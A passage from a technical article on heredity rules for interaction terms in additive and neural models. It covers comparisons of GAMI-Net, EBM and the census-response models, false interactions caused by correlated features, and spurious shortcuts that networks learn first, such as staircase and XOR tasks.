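Most benchmarks compare complete methods that differ in much more than heredity. Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net and EBM on 20 regression data sets, and GAMI-Net had the lower average error on a small majority of them. They concluded that neither is reliably better. GAMI-Net tends to do well when the true curves are smooth, and EBM when they have steps.

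Enouen and Liu tested their networks on seven data sets but never varied $\tau$, so their results do not measure the effect of heredity. The results show that extra interactions can reduce accuracy. On household energy use data, the error was 0.718 with main effects only, 0.763 with pairs added and 0.808 with triples added as well. An ordinary neural network had an error of 0.945. Interactions helped elsewhere, for example in distinguishing particle collisions, where the AUC rose from 0.771 with main effects only to 0.802 with interactions of up to five features.

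Hu and colleagues compared GAMI-Net, EBM and GAMI-Lin-T, which searches all feature pairs without a heredity rule. They simulated 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. The table shows mean squared errors for data sets of 50,000 observations in which related features had a correlation of 0.5. Noise contributes 0.25 to each error.

| True interactions | GAMI-Net (weak heredity) | GAMI-Lin-T (no heredity rule) | EBM (no heredity rule) |
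|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs of the ten features | 0.290 | 0.318 | 0.891 |
| Eight pairs of various shapes | 0.342 | 0.275 | 0.413 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0.460 | 0.286 | 0.505 |
| Six pairs and two triples | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.953 |

GAMI-Net did worse than GAMI-Lin-T in the two middle cases because it missed two real interactions in each. The heredity rule did not cause these misses, since all ten features had main effects and the rule therefore permitted every real interaction. EBM, which has no such rule, missed the same interactions. GAMI-Net and EBM both use the four-quadrant scoring method, which fits sine waves poorly. In the case with eight pairs, false pairs that resembled other interactions because of correlation ranked above the two missed ones. GAMI-Lin-T found those two by repeating the search after accounting for the stronger interactions.

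Another cause of EBM's large errors is that it never refits the main effects after adding interactions, which matters when features are correlated. With uncorrelated features, EBM's errors were much closer to those of the other two.

### Switching heredity on and off

Yang and colleagues also ran GAMI-Net with and without heredity, changing nothing else. They used the bank data, hourly bike rentals and a simulated data set with 100 features, six of which mattered. The number of main effects that survived in the models they describe determines how many feature pairs the rule excludes.

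| Data | Main effects kept | Pairs excluded by heredity | Test result with heredity | Test result without heredity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 6 of 100 | 4,371 of 4,950 | error 1.044 | error 1.045 |
| Bank clients | 11 of 16 | 10 of 120 | AUC 93.33% | AUC 93.33% |
| Bike rentals | 9 of 12 | 3 of 66 | error 53.68 | error 53.68 |

The two real data sets barely test the rule, because so many main effects were kept that nearly every pair remained eligible. For bike rentals, the two versions also had the same training error and the same validation error, so they probably selected the same interactions.

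In the simulation, heredity excluded 88% of the pairs, but both real interactions remained eligible because they had parent effects. The errors were already close to 1, the minimum that the noise allows. Even without heredity, GAMI-Net trained only the 20 highest-scoring pairs and pruned those that did not help on validation data, which may have removed most chance interactions. Yang and colleagues report the errors of both versions but not how many false interactions each selected, so the experiment doesn't show whether heredity removed any.

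In *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates with Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions*, Ibrahim, Mazumder and colleagues (2021) compared models with and without strong heredity on a larger problem. They predicted what percentage of households in each of about 74,000 US census tracts would respond to a survey without a follow-up visit. The data had 295 features, and so 43,365 pairs. Their additive model uses smooth curves and surfaces instead of neural networks and adds a fixed penalty for each effect it includes. They also fitted linear models with the lasso (no heredity) and with Hazimeh and Mazumder's method (strong heredity). The table gives averages over 20 random splits of the data.

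| Model | Heredity | Features used | Main effects | Interactions | Test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves and surfaces | None | 154 | 33 | 201 | 6.442 |
| Curves and surfaces | Strong | 133 | 133 | 255 | 6.425 |
| Linear | None | 262 | 75 | 1,592 | 6.514 |
| Linear | Strong | 276 | 276 | 4,107 | 6.528 |

Ibrahim and colleagues found that strong heredity made the additive model about 0.3% more accurate, a statistically significant difference. It also reduced the number of features. But both models with heredity had more interactions than their counterparts without it, and the linear one had more than twice as many. Like glinternet, both could satisfy heredity by adding main effects instead of dropping interactions.

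These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of heredity. The two linear models come from different methods. For the additive model with heredity, Ibrahim and colleagues reused the amount of smoothing that worked best without heredity, and they mention running the model on a reduced set of 800 feature pairs. The count of 33 main effects in the version without heredity is probably too low, because the surface for a pair of features can also contain their main effects.

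EBM had an error of 6.475 on the census data, and GAMI-Net had 6.573. GAMI-Net's result provides little evidence about weak heredity. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tune its settings because one run took three days. It also kept 224 of the 295 main effects, so about 94% of the pairs were still eligible.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten features, four of which mattered, and three real interactions that all satisfied strong heredity. With 100 observations, the additive model found the three interactions in 100%, 100% and 96% of the data sets when it was built with heredity, and in 69%, 18% and 0% when it was not. But the selection scores imply that the version with heredity also selected about three false interactions per data set, so it apparently selected all six pairs of the four real features. The version without heredity seems to have selected few false interactions,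 but its prediction error was higher, at 0.220 compared with 0.180.

With 400 observations, the version with heredity still identified the real interactions somewhat more reliably, but it now predicted slightly worse, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.035 for the version without it.

The comparisons of GAMI-Net and the census model with and without heredity date from 2020 and 2021. They remain direct evidence of how heredity affects these models' accuracy, though newer versions of EBM and other software may rank differently on accuracy.

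### What equal accuracy can show

If a model predicts test data equally well with and without heredity, the remaining terms can supply almost everything the excluded pairs would add to predictions on data from the same source. That is a good reason to use heredity if the aim is a smaller or more readable model.

Some of the excluded interactions may be real rather than spurious, but too small to noticeably affect test error. For example, if a real interaction typically shifts the predicted number of bike rentals by 5 per hour, leaving it out would raise GAMI-Net's error from 53.68 to about 53.91. That increase of about 0.23 is much smaller than the error's variation between repetitions, which was about 1.8.

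Other terms can also replace a real effect. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes a simulated outcome that depends directly on three features. One of the three is almost a function of a fourth feature, which has no direct effect. Replacing the real feature with the fourth raised the error only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between runs.

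Similar accuracy does not show that the interactions left in a model are real, either. Hu and colleagues fitted their three additive models to a million home mortgages to predict which borrowers would have trouble repaying. The AUCs were 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, 0.853 for EBM and 0.850 for GAMI-Net, but the leading interactions differed. GAMI-Lin-T gave high importance to the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score, which EBM's search did not identify. EBM instead selected several interactions involving a late-payment indicator that applied to only 0.2% of observations.

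As in the simulations, removing an unstable combination would lower the accuracy measured on test data from the same source, and so would removing an unstable pattern in a single feature. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) cites an additive model of pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was an artifact of triage, which is how hospitals decide whom to treat first. It would also appear in other patients from the same hospitals, so a model without it would probably have a higher test error.

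## False interactions caused by correlated features

Substitute interactions arise when the product of two correlated features approximates a curved main effect, as Friedman and Popescu warned in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. A heredity rule is a poor way to choose between the product and the curve, because it depends on whether the features have main effects, not on whether the product adds anything beyond the curve.

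### A worked example

Suppose the true relationship is

$$y = x + z + x^2$$

where $x$ and $z$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. There is no noise and no interaction. An analyst who expects straight-line effects fits $x$, $z$ and the product $xz$.

The product is uncorrelated with $x$ and with $z$, so both of those coefficients come out at 1, as they should. The coefficient of the product depends only on how closely $xz$ follows $x^2$. For normal variables with correlation $\rho$,

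$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x^2, xz)}{\operatorname{Var}(xz)} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2} = \frac{1.6}{1.64} \approx 0.98$$

The false interaction looks about as strong as the real linear effects. With unlimited data, it cuts the mean squared error from 2.00 to $2 - 1.6^2/1.64 \approx 0.44$.

Strong heredity allows the product because both parents have real effects. The product even satisfies the constraints of the hierarchical lasso, since 0.98 is just below the main effects of 1.

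Now suppose the model goes into use somewhere where $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated, while the true relationship stays the same.

| Terms in the model | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $z$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $x$, $z$, $xz$ | 0.44 | 3.56 |
| $x$, $z$, $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |

The curve that the model no longer captures accounts for 2.00 of the 3.56. The product, which is now uncorrelated with $x^2$, adds 0.95, and the model's constant, which the analyst estimated when $xz$ averaged 0.8 instead of 0, adds 0.61. The model with the product remains the better of the first two while the correlation stays above about 0.32. A substitute interaction can therefore become an unstable combination even though the effects of $x$ and $z$ on the outcome never change.

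Adding $x^2$ to the model solves the problem, because the coefficient of $xz$ then falls to zero. With few, noisy observations, a selection method may still pick $xz$ instead of $x^2$, because the two have a correlation of 0.88.

Strong heredity can help if $z$ has no effect of its own. With $y = x + x^2$, a joint fit gives $z$ a coefficient of zero, and a method that therefore drops $z$ also excludes the product. But $z$ still has a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome because it is correlated with $x$, so a screen that tests one feature at a time would keep $z$ and make the false product eligible.

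### Simulations with straight and curved main effects

Matuschek and Kliegl (2015) simulated this problem in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, using 100 data sets of 1,000 observations for each case. They drew $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and made $z$ depend partly on $x$. They fitted models with different kinds of main effects and recorded the average t-value of the product, which is its coefficient divided by its standard error. Analysts usually call an effect significant if its t-value is above about 2 in absolute value.

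| True outcome, apart from noise | How $z$ depends on $x$ | Main effects in the fitted model | Average t-value of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Linearly, correlation 0.45 | Straight lines | 3.57 |
| $x^2$ | Linearly, correlation 0.45 | $x$ and $x^2$ | 0.19 |
| $x^2$ | Linearly, correlation 0.45 | Flexible curves, fitted first | −0.04 |
| $xz$ | Linearly, correlation 0.45 | Flexible curves, fitted first | 3.37 |
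| $x^3$ | $z = 4x^2$ plus noise | $x$ and $x^2$ | 4.06 |
| $x^3$ | $z = 4x^2$ plus noise | Flexible curves, fitted first | 0.32 |

Matuschek and Kliegl report average t-values rather than error rates, but the error rates can be roughly estimated from these averages. If t-values vary between data sets with a standard deviation of about 1, as they normally do, an average of 3.57 means that about 94% of the data sets had a significant false interaction. With flexible curves, the rate would be close to the intended 5%.

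The cases with $x^3$ show that false interactions can occur even when the correlation between features is low. In these cases, $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated because $z$ is high at both ends of the range of $x$. Their product still contains $4x^3$, so it can approximate a cubic curve. Adding a flexible curve helps, but adding a squared term does not.

In the first case, a linear model with a strict heredity rule would have excluded the false product, because $x^2$ has no upward or downward trend between −1 and 1, and neither feature has a linear effect. If $x$ instead ranged from 0 to 2, the same curve would rise steadily, so $x$ would have a strong linear effect and weak heredity would admit the product.

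The flexible curves are splines, smooth functions that can bend more when the data support it. Matuschek and Kliegl first fit a spline for each feature, then test whether the product explains anything in the residuals. They don't fit everything at once because the method penalizes bends in the splines but not the product, which gives the product a slight advantage.

They also applied the test to eye movements during reading. In one experiment, older adults read 144 German sentences. In a linear model, the effect of a word's frequency on how long people looked at it depended on the word's length (t = 3.9). Frequent words tend to be short, and the effect of frequency is curved. With splines for both features, the t-value of the interaction was −0.53.

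A study of Uighur, a language with many suffixes, found two significant interactions involving where in a word the eyes land. The interaction between word length and suffix length disappeared, its t-value falling from 3.06 to 0.38. The interaction between word length and the size of the preceding eye movement barely changed, from −8.46 to −7.93. A heredity constraint would have allowed both interactions, because word length, suffix length and the size of the eye movement all had significant main effects.

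### When curves hide a real interaction

Flexible curves can also imitate a real interaction. In the simulation where the outcome was $xz$, the true coefficient was 1, but the test on the residuals gave an average estimate of 0.45 because the splines had absorbed the rest. Without the splines, the average t-value would have been about 7.5 instead of 3.37. The test still found this interaction in most data sets, but it would usually miss an interaction half as strong, which a test without splines would usually find.

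The loss grows quickly with the correlation. Suppose the outcome is $x + z + xz$, and $x$ and $z$ are again normal with a correlation of 0.8. Curves for $x$ and $z$ can then reproduce about 95% of the variance of the product, which leaves very little for a test on the residuals to detect. These false curves also predict poorly if the correlation changes. If it falls to 0, a model with only the curves has an error of 2.59, compared with 1.64 for a model with only straight lines and 0 for a model with the product.

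*Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the same confusion in boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. As the correlation between features rose, interaction effects could be partly attributed to the main effects, and the estimated curves became less accurate.

When two features are always equal, the data contain no information about which description is right. Enouen and Liu give the example of $x_1x_2$, which is then identical to both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. One common way of separating the effects assigns each feature everything that its value predicts, so each gets a curve equal to the whole function. The two curves add up to twice the function, so the interaction has to be $-x_1x_2$, the negative of the true function, to compensate.

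Matuschek and Kliegl therefore call an interaction ambiguous, not disproved, when curved effects of the individual features can replace it. They prefer the curved effects if nothing else favors the interaction, because such effects usually need a simpler theory. Only an experiment that varies the two features separately can settle the question. In the worked example, a few observations with a high $x$ and a negative $z$ would be especially informative, because $x^2$ and $xz$ have opposite signs there.

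Neural additive models such as GAMI-Net fit a curve for each feature before they look for interactions. This order would protect them against many substitute interactions even without their heredity rule.

### Discouraging trees from mixing features

Decision trees can represent a curve by splitting on the same feature several times. But they often switch to a correlated feature instead, even if it improves the fit only slightly more. Once two features appear on the same path through a tree, the model can contain an interaction between them.

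When the algorithm compares possible splits, Friedman and Popescu multiply a feature's estimated improvement by a number $\kappa$ greater than 1 if that feature already appears higher up on the path. Suppose a tree that predicts heating costs has split on floor area, and the next split would improve the fit by 10 units using the number of rooms or by 9 using floor area again. The ordinary algorithm would choose the number of rooms, but with $\kappa = 1.2$ the improvement from floor area counts as 10.8, so the algorithm chooses floor area.

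This incentive makes the two features less likely to define a rule together, but the number of rooms can still enter the model elsewhere, for example in a tree of its own. Heredity doesn't make a joint rule less likely once both features have main effects.

The incentive applies to every new feature on a path, including features in real interactions. Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not worsen predictions on held-out data. This works well against substitute interactions because repeated splits on one feature can replace them with little loss of accuracy, whereas a real interaction between uncorrelated features is hard to replace. When the features are highly correlated, however, curves can replace a real interaction too, and held-out data from the same source will not reveal the mistake.

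The method works only for models built from trees. Friedman and Popescu also warn that it is less effective when features depend on each other in ways other than strong linear correlation.

### Comparing with data that contain no interactions

An analyst can also ask how strong an interaction the same algorithm would find if there were none. Friedman and Popescu generate suitable data in three steps:

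1. They fit a model with main effects only.
2. They take its predictions as new outcomes and add its residuals, shuffled among the observations.
3. They train the full model on these artificial outcomes and measure its interactions.

Repeating the last two steps gives a range of values to compare with the original result. The artificial data keep the correlations between features and the curved main effects, so substitute interactions appear in them too. If the main-effects model in the first step can fit the curve in the worked example, a model with $x$, $z$ and $xz$ would also give $xz$ a coefficient of about 0.98 on the artificial data, so the original 0.98 would not be evidence of an interaction.

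*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler procedure called PINT. For each feature, PINT measures how much the effect of changing that feature varies across observations. If the feature took part in no interactions, the effect would be the same for every observation. PINT then shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and measures the variation again, typically 100 or 200 times. It flags a feature if the variation measured on the original data exceeds 95% of the values from shuffled data.

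Shuffling the outcomes removes the main effects along with the interactions, which is a weakness when the concern is substitute interactions. In the worked example, the shuffled data contain no curve for the product to approximate, so the product's coefficient is close to zero in those data, and PINT would flag both $x$ and $z$. Herbinger and colleagues allow for such cases by proving that the chance of wrongly flagging a feature is at most 5% plus an extra term, which is positive if the algorithm finds false interactions more readily in the original data than in shuffled data.

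In tests of PINT, a feature $x_3$ had a correlation of about 0.9 with $x_2$, and the only real interaction was between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The main risk was that the model would use $x_1x_3$ in place of $x_1x_2$. When all main effects were linear, PINT wrongly flagged $x_3$ in no more than 5% of 1,000 data sets. Strong heredity would have admitted $x_1x_3$ because both features had main effects, so PINT was the better guard in this case. With nonlinear main effects, PINT's error rate rose above 5% when the correlation was about 0.9, but not when it was about 0.5. The error rate was highest when PINT measured effects with a method that evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in the data.

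Herbinger and colleagues also constructed a case in which PINT fails. The outcome was proportional to $x_1\exp(x_2)$, and $x_3$ was almost exactly $\exp(x_2)$. The model could learn the simple product $x_1x_3$ more easily than the true function, and PINT flagged $x_3$ too often. Heredity does no better here, because $x_1$ averages zero and so neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ has a main effect. Strong heredity therefore excludes the real interaction along with the false one, while weak heredity admits both because $x_1$ has a main effect.

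### Describing the interactions in a trained model

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that also shows the form of an interaction. The method divides one feature's range into intervals and measures, for each observation, how steeply the model's prediction changes across the interval. It then fits smooth curves to find which other features explain the differences in slope. For the function $x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$. Among observations with the same $x_1$, the slope varies only with $x_2$, which reveals the interaction.

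In simulations with nine features, SAILS reliably detected interactions even when features were correlated. It found no interaction for an irrelevant feature that had a correlation of about 0.85 with the feature under study. But correlation made it worse at identifying the form of an interaction. The main tests applied SAILS to the true function instead of a trained model, so they measure how well it describes a given function, not whether a trained model's interactions are real.

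This distinction matters for substitute interactions. In the worked example, the model with the false product has a slope of $1 + 0.98z$ in $x$, while the true slope is $1 + 2x$. SAILS would correctly report that the model has an interaction between $x$ and $z$, even though the process that produced the data has none. Heredity restricts which interactions a model can learn, whereas SAILS describes the learned interactions after training. An analyst could use SAILS to check whether an interaction persists after refitting the model with more flexible main effects.

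Heiß and colleagues applied SAILS to boosted trees that predicted electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. They found that solar radiation interacted with each of the six other features, including temperature and the time of day, with some approximate p-values below $10^{-100}$. Solar radiation also depends on the time of day and the season, so some of these interactions could be substitutes for curved main effects. P-values calculated from the model's own predictions are not enough to rule that out.

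## Spurious combinations in training data and what networks learn from them

More flexible curves offer no protection against an unstable combination, which really does predict the label in the training data and then fails elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate the problem with a training set of four phrases, each with a positive or negative label:

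| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | + |
| very bad | − |
| not good | − |
| not bad | + |

Designers of language data sets often try to remove spurious correlations by balancing, which means adding or deleting examples until a suspicious feature no longer predicts the label. The four phrases are already balanced for single words, since each word occurs once with each label. A model can still reach perfect training accuracy either by learning that "good" is positive, "bad" is negative and "not" reverses them, or by memorizing the four word pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest testing the model on "not very good" and on "good" alone. A model that memorized the pairs gets the first wrong because it contains "very good", and has to guess on the second because it contains no memorized pair.

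### Balanced and unbalanced phrases

Let $x_1$ be +1 for "very" and −1 for "not", and let $x_2$ be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". On the four training phrases, the memorized pairs and the correct rule for negation both equal $x_1x_2$, the same pure interaction as the hallway light. A procedure that selects main effects first finds none, so it excludes the product. Heredity therefore blocks both the memorized pairs and the correct rule. These two solutions differ only on phrases outside the training set, so no rule based on effect sizes in the training data can distinguish them.

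Now suppose "very good" occurs three times and the other phrases once each. Three of the four examples with "very" are positive, as are three of the four with "good", while examples with "not" and examples with "bad" are still positive half the time. Each feature now has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, which reaches three standard errors after about 144 examples. A linear fit without the product gives each feature a coefficient of 0.2, so both parents enter the model and strong heredity allows the product. Once the product is added, its coefficient is 1 and both main effects fall to zero.

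The product became eligible only because one phrase is more common than the others. The words still mean the same thing, and memorizing the pairs is as risky as before.

Strict heredity works badly on balanced data because balancing removes the main effects of single words. Without main effects, the rule excludes every pair of words, including those the model needs.

Balancing pairs of words as well does not solve the problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky start from the four input pairs of exclusive-or and add four examples that put an extra symbol before the same pairs and have the opposite labels. Each pair now occurs equally often with both labels, so the pairs carry no information about the label. If designers balanced every combination up to the length of the longest document, the data set would contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing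 removes all the spurious patterns and keeps the useful ones.

They also doubt that designers should remove every such pattern. Readers rely on default meanings when context is missing, and "good" by itself is usually positive. A model trained with strict heredity on the balanced phrases would have no default for "good", whereas the main effects in the unbalanced version at least point in the right direction.

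Another form of balancing deletes the examples that an existing model solves easily. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test built this way, early models scored 47% and later ones 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains to larger models finding subtler correlations, although part of the improvement may reflect better language understanding.

### Why training favors terms with parents

Ordinary neural networks have no heredity rule, but their training already favors interactions whose lower-order terms are present. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 inputs, each equal to −1 or +1. One was a parity, the single product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. The other was the staircase function

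$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

The network made no real progress on the ten-way product alone (the parity), but it learned the staircase almost perfectly, including that same product. Its Fourier coefficients for the staircase grew in order, starting with $x_1$ and ending with the ten-way product.

Gradient training reduces the error through small changes to the weights, so it needs partial patterns that already help. In the staircase, $x_1$ helps by itself. Once some neurons represent $x_1$, combining it with $x_2$ reduces the error further, and that product makes the next term easy to find. A search that extended the current term by one input at a time would examine at most $30 + 29 + \cdots + 21 = 255$ candidates. In the parity, no group of nine or fewer inputs correlates with the outcome, and there are about 30 million groups of ten.

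A function has the staircase property if every term with two or more features has at least one feature that can be removed to leave another term in the function. For pairs, this is weak heredity. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network can learn any such function in time polynomial in the number of inputs and terms. Their proof covers an unusual network that has squared activations and sparse random connections and learns one layer at a time. They conjecture that ordinary networks behave similarly, and the experiment, which used a standard network, supports this.

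Later work found that the network's inductive bias is somewhat less strict than heredity. The merged-staircase property, which Abbe and two co-authors introduced in 2022, requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function $x_3 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_2$ qualifies, because the last term adds only $x_2$. Weak heredity would exclude $x_1x_2$, since neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has a main effect. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines hierarchical staircase functions, a wider class that includes the original staircases.

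Greedy decision trees, which choose one split at a time, have nearly the same bias. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, consider functions that depend on a few of $d$ balanced binary features. If the function has the merged-staircase property and its coefficients do not happen to cancel, the number of examples a greedy tree needs grows only with $\log d$. Without the property, the number grows exponentially with $d$. A tree chosen by comparing all possible trees would need only about $\log d$ examples in both cases, so the exponential requirement comes from the greedy search rather than from a lack of information in the data.

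A parent term does little to help a tree if its coefficient is very small. For the function $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, Tan and colleagues show that the minimum number of examples needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$ until it reaches the exponential limit. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum a hundredfold.

Networks learn interactions between two features more easily than trees do. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn exclusive-or from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. The bias of networks therefore mainly affects how quickly they learn pairwise interactions, while long parities can be infeasible to learn in practice.

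The strength of the preference also depends on the type of network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler fully connected networks on data with one or more noisy parities. The transformers coped better with noise but had trouble learning complex parities, even ones that predicted the label very well. The fully connected networks overfitted more but kept improving on complex parities as the data grew. Paren did not match the two types for size or training settings, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

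Extra data did not reliably help the transformers. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow learning enough to lower final accuracy. A transformer that misses a genuine parity may therefore need more training steps rather than more examples.

### A planted shortcut beside a complex true rule

If networks learn simple patterns first, a simple shortcut can interfere with learning a complex true rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured this with artificial data in *Complexity Matters*. The label equals the core feature, which is a function of one group of binary inputs. The spurious feature is a simpler function of a second group, and it agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining inputs are irrelevant. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at $\lambda = 1$ it would always match the label.

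The core and spurious features were either both parities or both staircases. Qiu and colleagues turned each staircase into a yes-or-no function by recording only whether its sum was negative. They trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on a stream of fresh examples and tested it on data in which the two features were unrelated.

| Type of function | Inputs in spurious feature | Inputs in core feature | What the network learned at λ = 0.9 |
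|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 4 | 10 | Spurious feature first, core feature much later |
| Staircase | 7 | 14 | Parts of both at the same time |

Simpler spurious features delayed the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. Training time changed little as the correlation increased to about $\lambda = 0.8$, then rose steeply. With unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at $\lambda = 0.99$. With only 20,000 examples, it learned the core feature poorly in many of the runs on parities.

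Part of the delay has a simple explanation. Once some neurons predict as well as possible from the spurious feature, they give the correct label a probability of $\lambda$ when the two features agree and $1-\lambda$ when they disagree. An example affects training in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Examples that agree therefore contribute $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ in total, and so do those that disagree. Without a shortcut the total would be 1/2, so the gradient that teaches the core feature shrinks to a fraction

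$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

of its normal size. That is 64% at $\lambda = 0.8$, 36% at 0.9 and 4% at 0.99. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network has not yet learned anything.

The network retained the spurious feature after learning the core feature. Separate groups of neurons represented the two features, and the spurious group kept large weights when $\lambda$ was high. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the network's reliance on the spurious group.

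Several methods for removing shortcuts assume a network learns the shortcut first. They stop training early, treat the examples the network gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight. This approach identified the exceptions well for the parities but poorly for the staircases, where the network learned both features together and reweighting did not improve accuracy on the exceptions.

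A strict heredity rule would not have helped in either experiment. In the parity experiment, both parities lack lower-order terms, so the rule excludes the true pattern along with the spurious one. In the staircase experiment, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the label's correlation is about 0.25 with the first input of the spurious staircase and about 0.21 with the first input of the true one. A procedure that ranks main effects would therefore pick the spurious input first. Weak heredity would then let it build both staircases, since each term extends an earlier one. Strong heredity would stop both at the first step, because the second input of each staircase has almost no main effect.

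### A simple shortcut against exclusive-or

Heredity constraints do worst when the shortcut has a main effect and the true rule has none. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze this case for networks in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their model, the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and a third input agrees with the label in all but a small share $m$ of the examples.

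They prove that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, with $m$ much smaller than $1/\log d$ for $d$ inputs, the network still relies on the shortcut after as much training as it would need to learn exclusive-or alone. Its accuracy then approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

When exceptions are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $m$, some neurons eventually learned the exclusive-or, and the network classified the exceptions correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive how fast the true pattern grows in a simplified version with one neuron. Its growth rate is

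$$2m(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{m}$$

which is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Going from one exception in ten to one in a thousand thus slows the growth almost thirtyfold.

A procedure that selects main effects first would do worse than the network here. It would keep the third input and leave out the exclusive-or, no matter how many exceptions the data contained. If 30% of the examples were exceptions, the third input would be right only 70% of the time and the exclusive-or would always be right, but the third input would still be the only one with a main effect. Weak heredity would admit useless products of the third input with other inputs and exclude the one product that determines the label.

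A shortcut that a network learns late can also be hard to detect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how readily a network learns a shortcut and finds that shortcuts more strongly correlated with the true label are easier to learn. When there are several shortcuts, however, the measure fails to detect one that the network learns after another. If the preference for low-order terms holds, networks would tend to learn single-feature shortcuts first and spurious pairs later, so removing a single-feature shortcut would not rule out a spurious pair.

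### Features that matter only in context

The word "not" predicts sentiment poorly by itself, but a model that ignores it will misread "not good". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to separate features like this from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency because its effect depends on the words around it.

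Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, including negation. This is broader than the usual meaning, since a good model has to use negation. In their view, a model is unreliable when it uses such a feature without the necessary context.

They compared the two types on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs for which a model judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the examples. They gave 90% of these examples the "neither" label. The necessary feature was the overlap in wording between the two sentences. High overlap often indicates that the first sentence implies the second, but "the doctor paid the actor" does not imply "the actor paid the doctor".

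Balancing the labels had different effects for the two features. A language model trained only on balanced examples with exclamation marks did about equally well on examples without them. One trained only on balanced examples with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap, especially when the first sentence implied the second. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require knowing that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap example may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

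Joshi and colleagues also erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the exclamation marks barely changed accuracy, while erasing the overlap sharply reduced it on the least common type of example. Strict heredity risks a roughly similar loss, because overlap has no main effect in balanced data, and a procedure that selects main effects first would discard it and every interaction it takes part in. The comparison is imperfect, because erasing a feature after training may also damage other information the model stored with it.

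In the unbalanced data, the same procedure would instead keep the exclamation marks because they have a strong main effect. Weak heredity would then make them eligible to interact with every other feature.

In one artificial task, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols of a sequence match or the symbol "2" occurs somewhere in it, but not both. Removing the "2" always flips the label, even in data where the two are uncorrelated. Joshi and colleagues found that a small recurrent network represented the "2" clearly regardless of how strongly the "2" correlated with the label. In a second task, where the "2" was irrelevant, the network represented it less clearly as the correlation weakened. Training on enough varied examples can therefore separate necessary features from irrelevant ones, which a rule based on main effects cannot do.

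### Which combinations heredity keeps out

The table applies to procedures that choose the main effects first.

| Pattern in the training data | Example | Strong heredity | Weak heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature shortcut | Exclamation marks with the "neither" label | Untouched | Untouched |
| Spurious pair with both parents | Fever in the town with the outbreak | Eligible | Eligible |
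| Spurious pair with one parent | First two inputs of the spurious staircase | Excluded | Eligible |
| Spurious pair with no parents | Memorized pairs in the balanced phrases | Excluded | Excluded |
| Genuine pair with no parents | Negation in the balanced phrases | Lost | Lost |

With enough training data, the hierarchical lasso would admit both the memorized pairs and the rule for negation, so the last two rows would change together.

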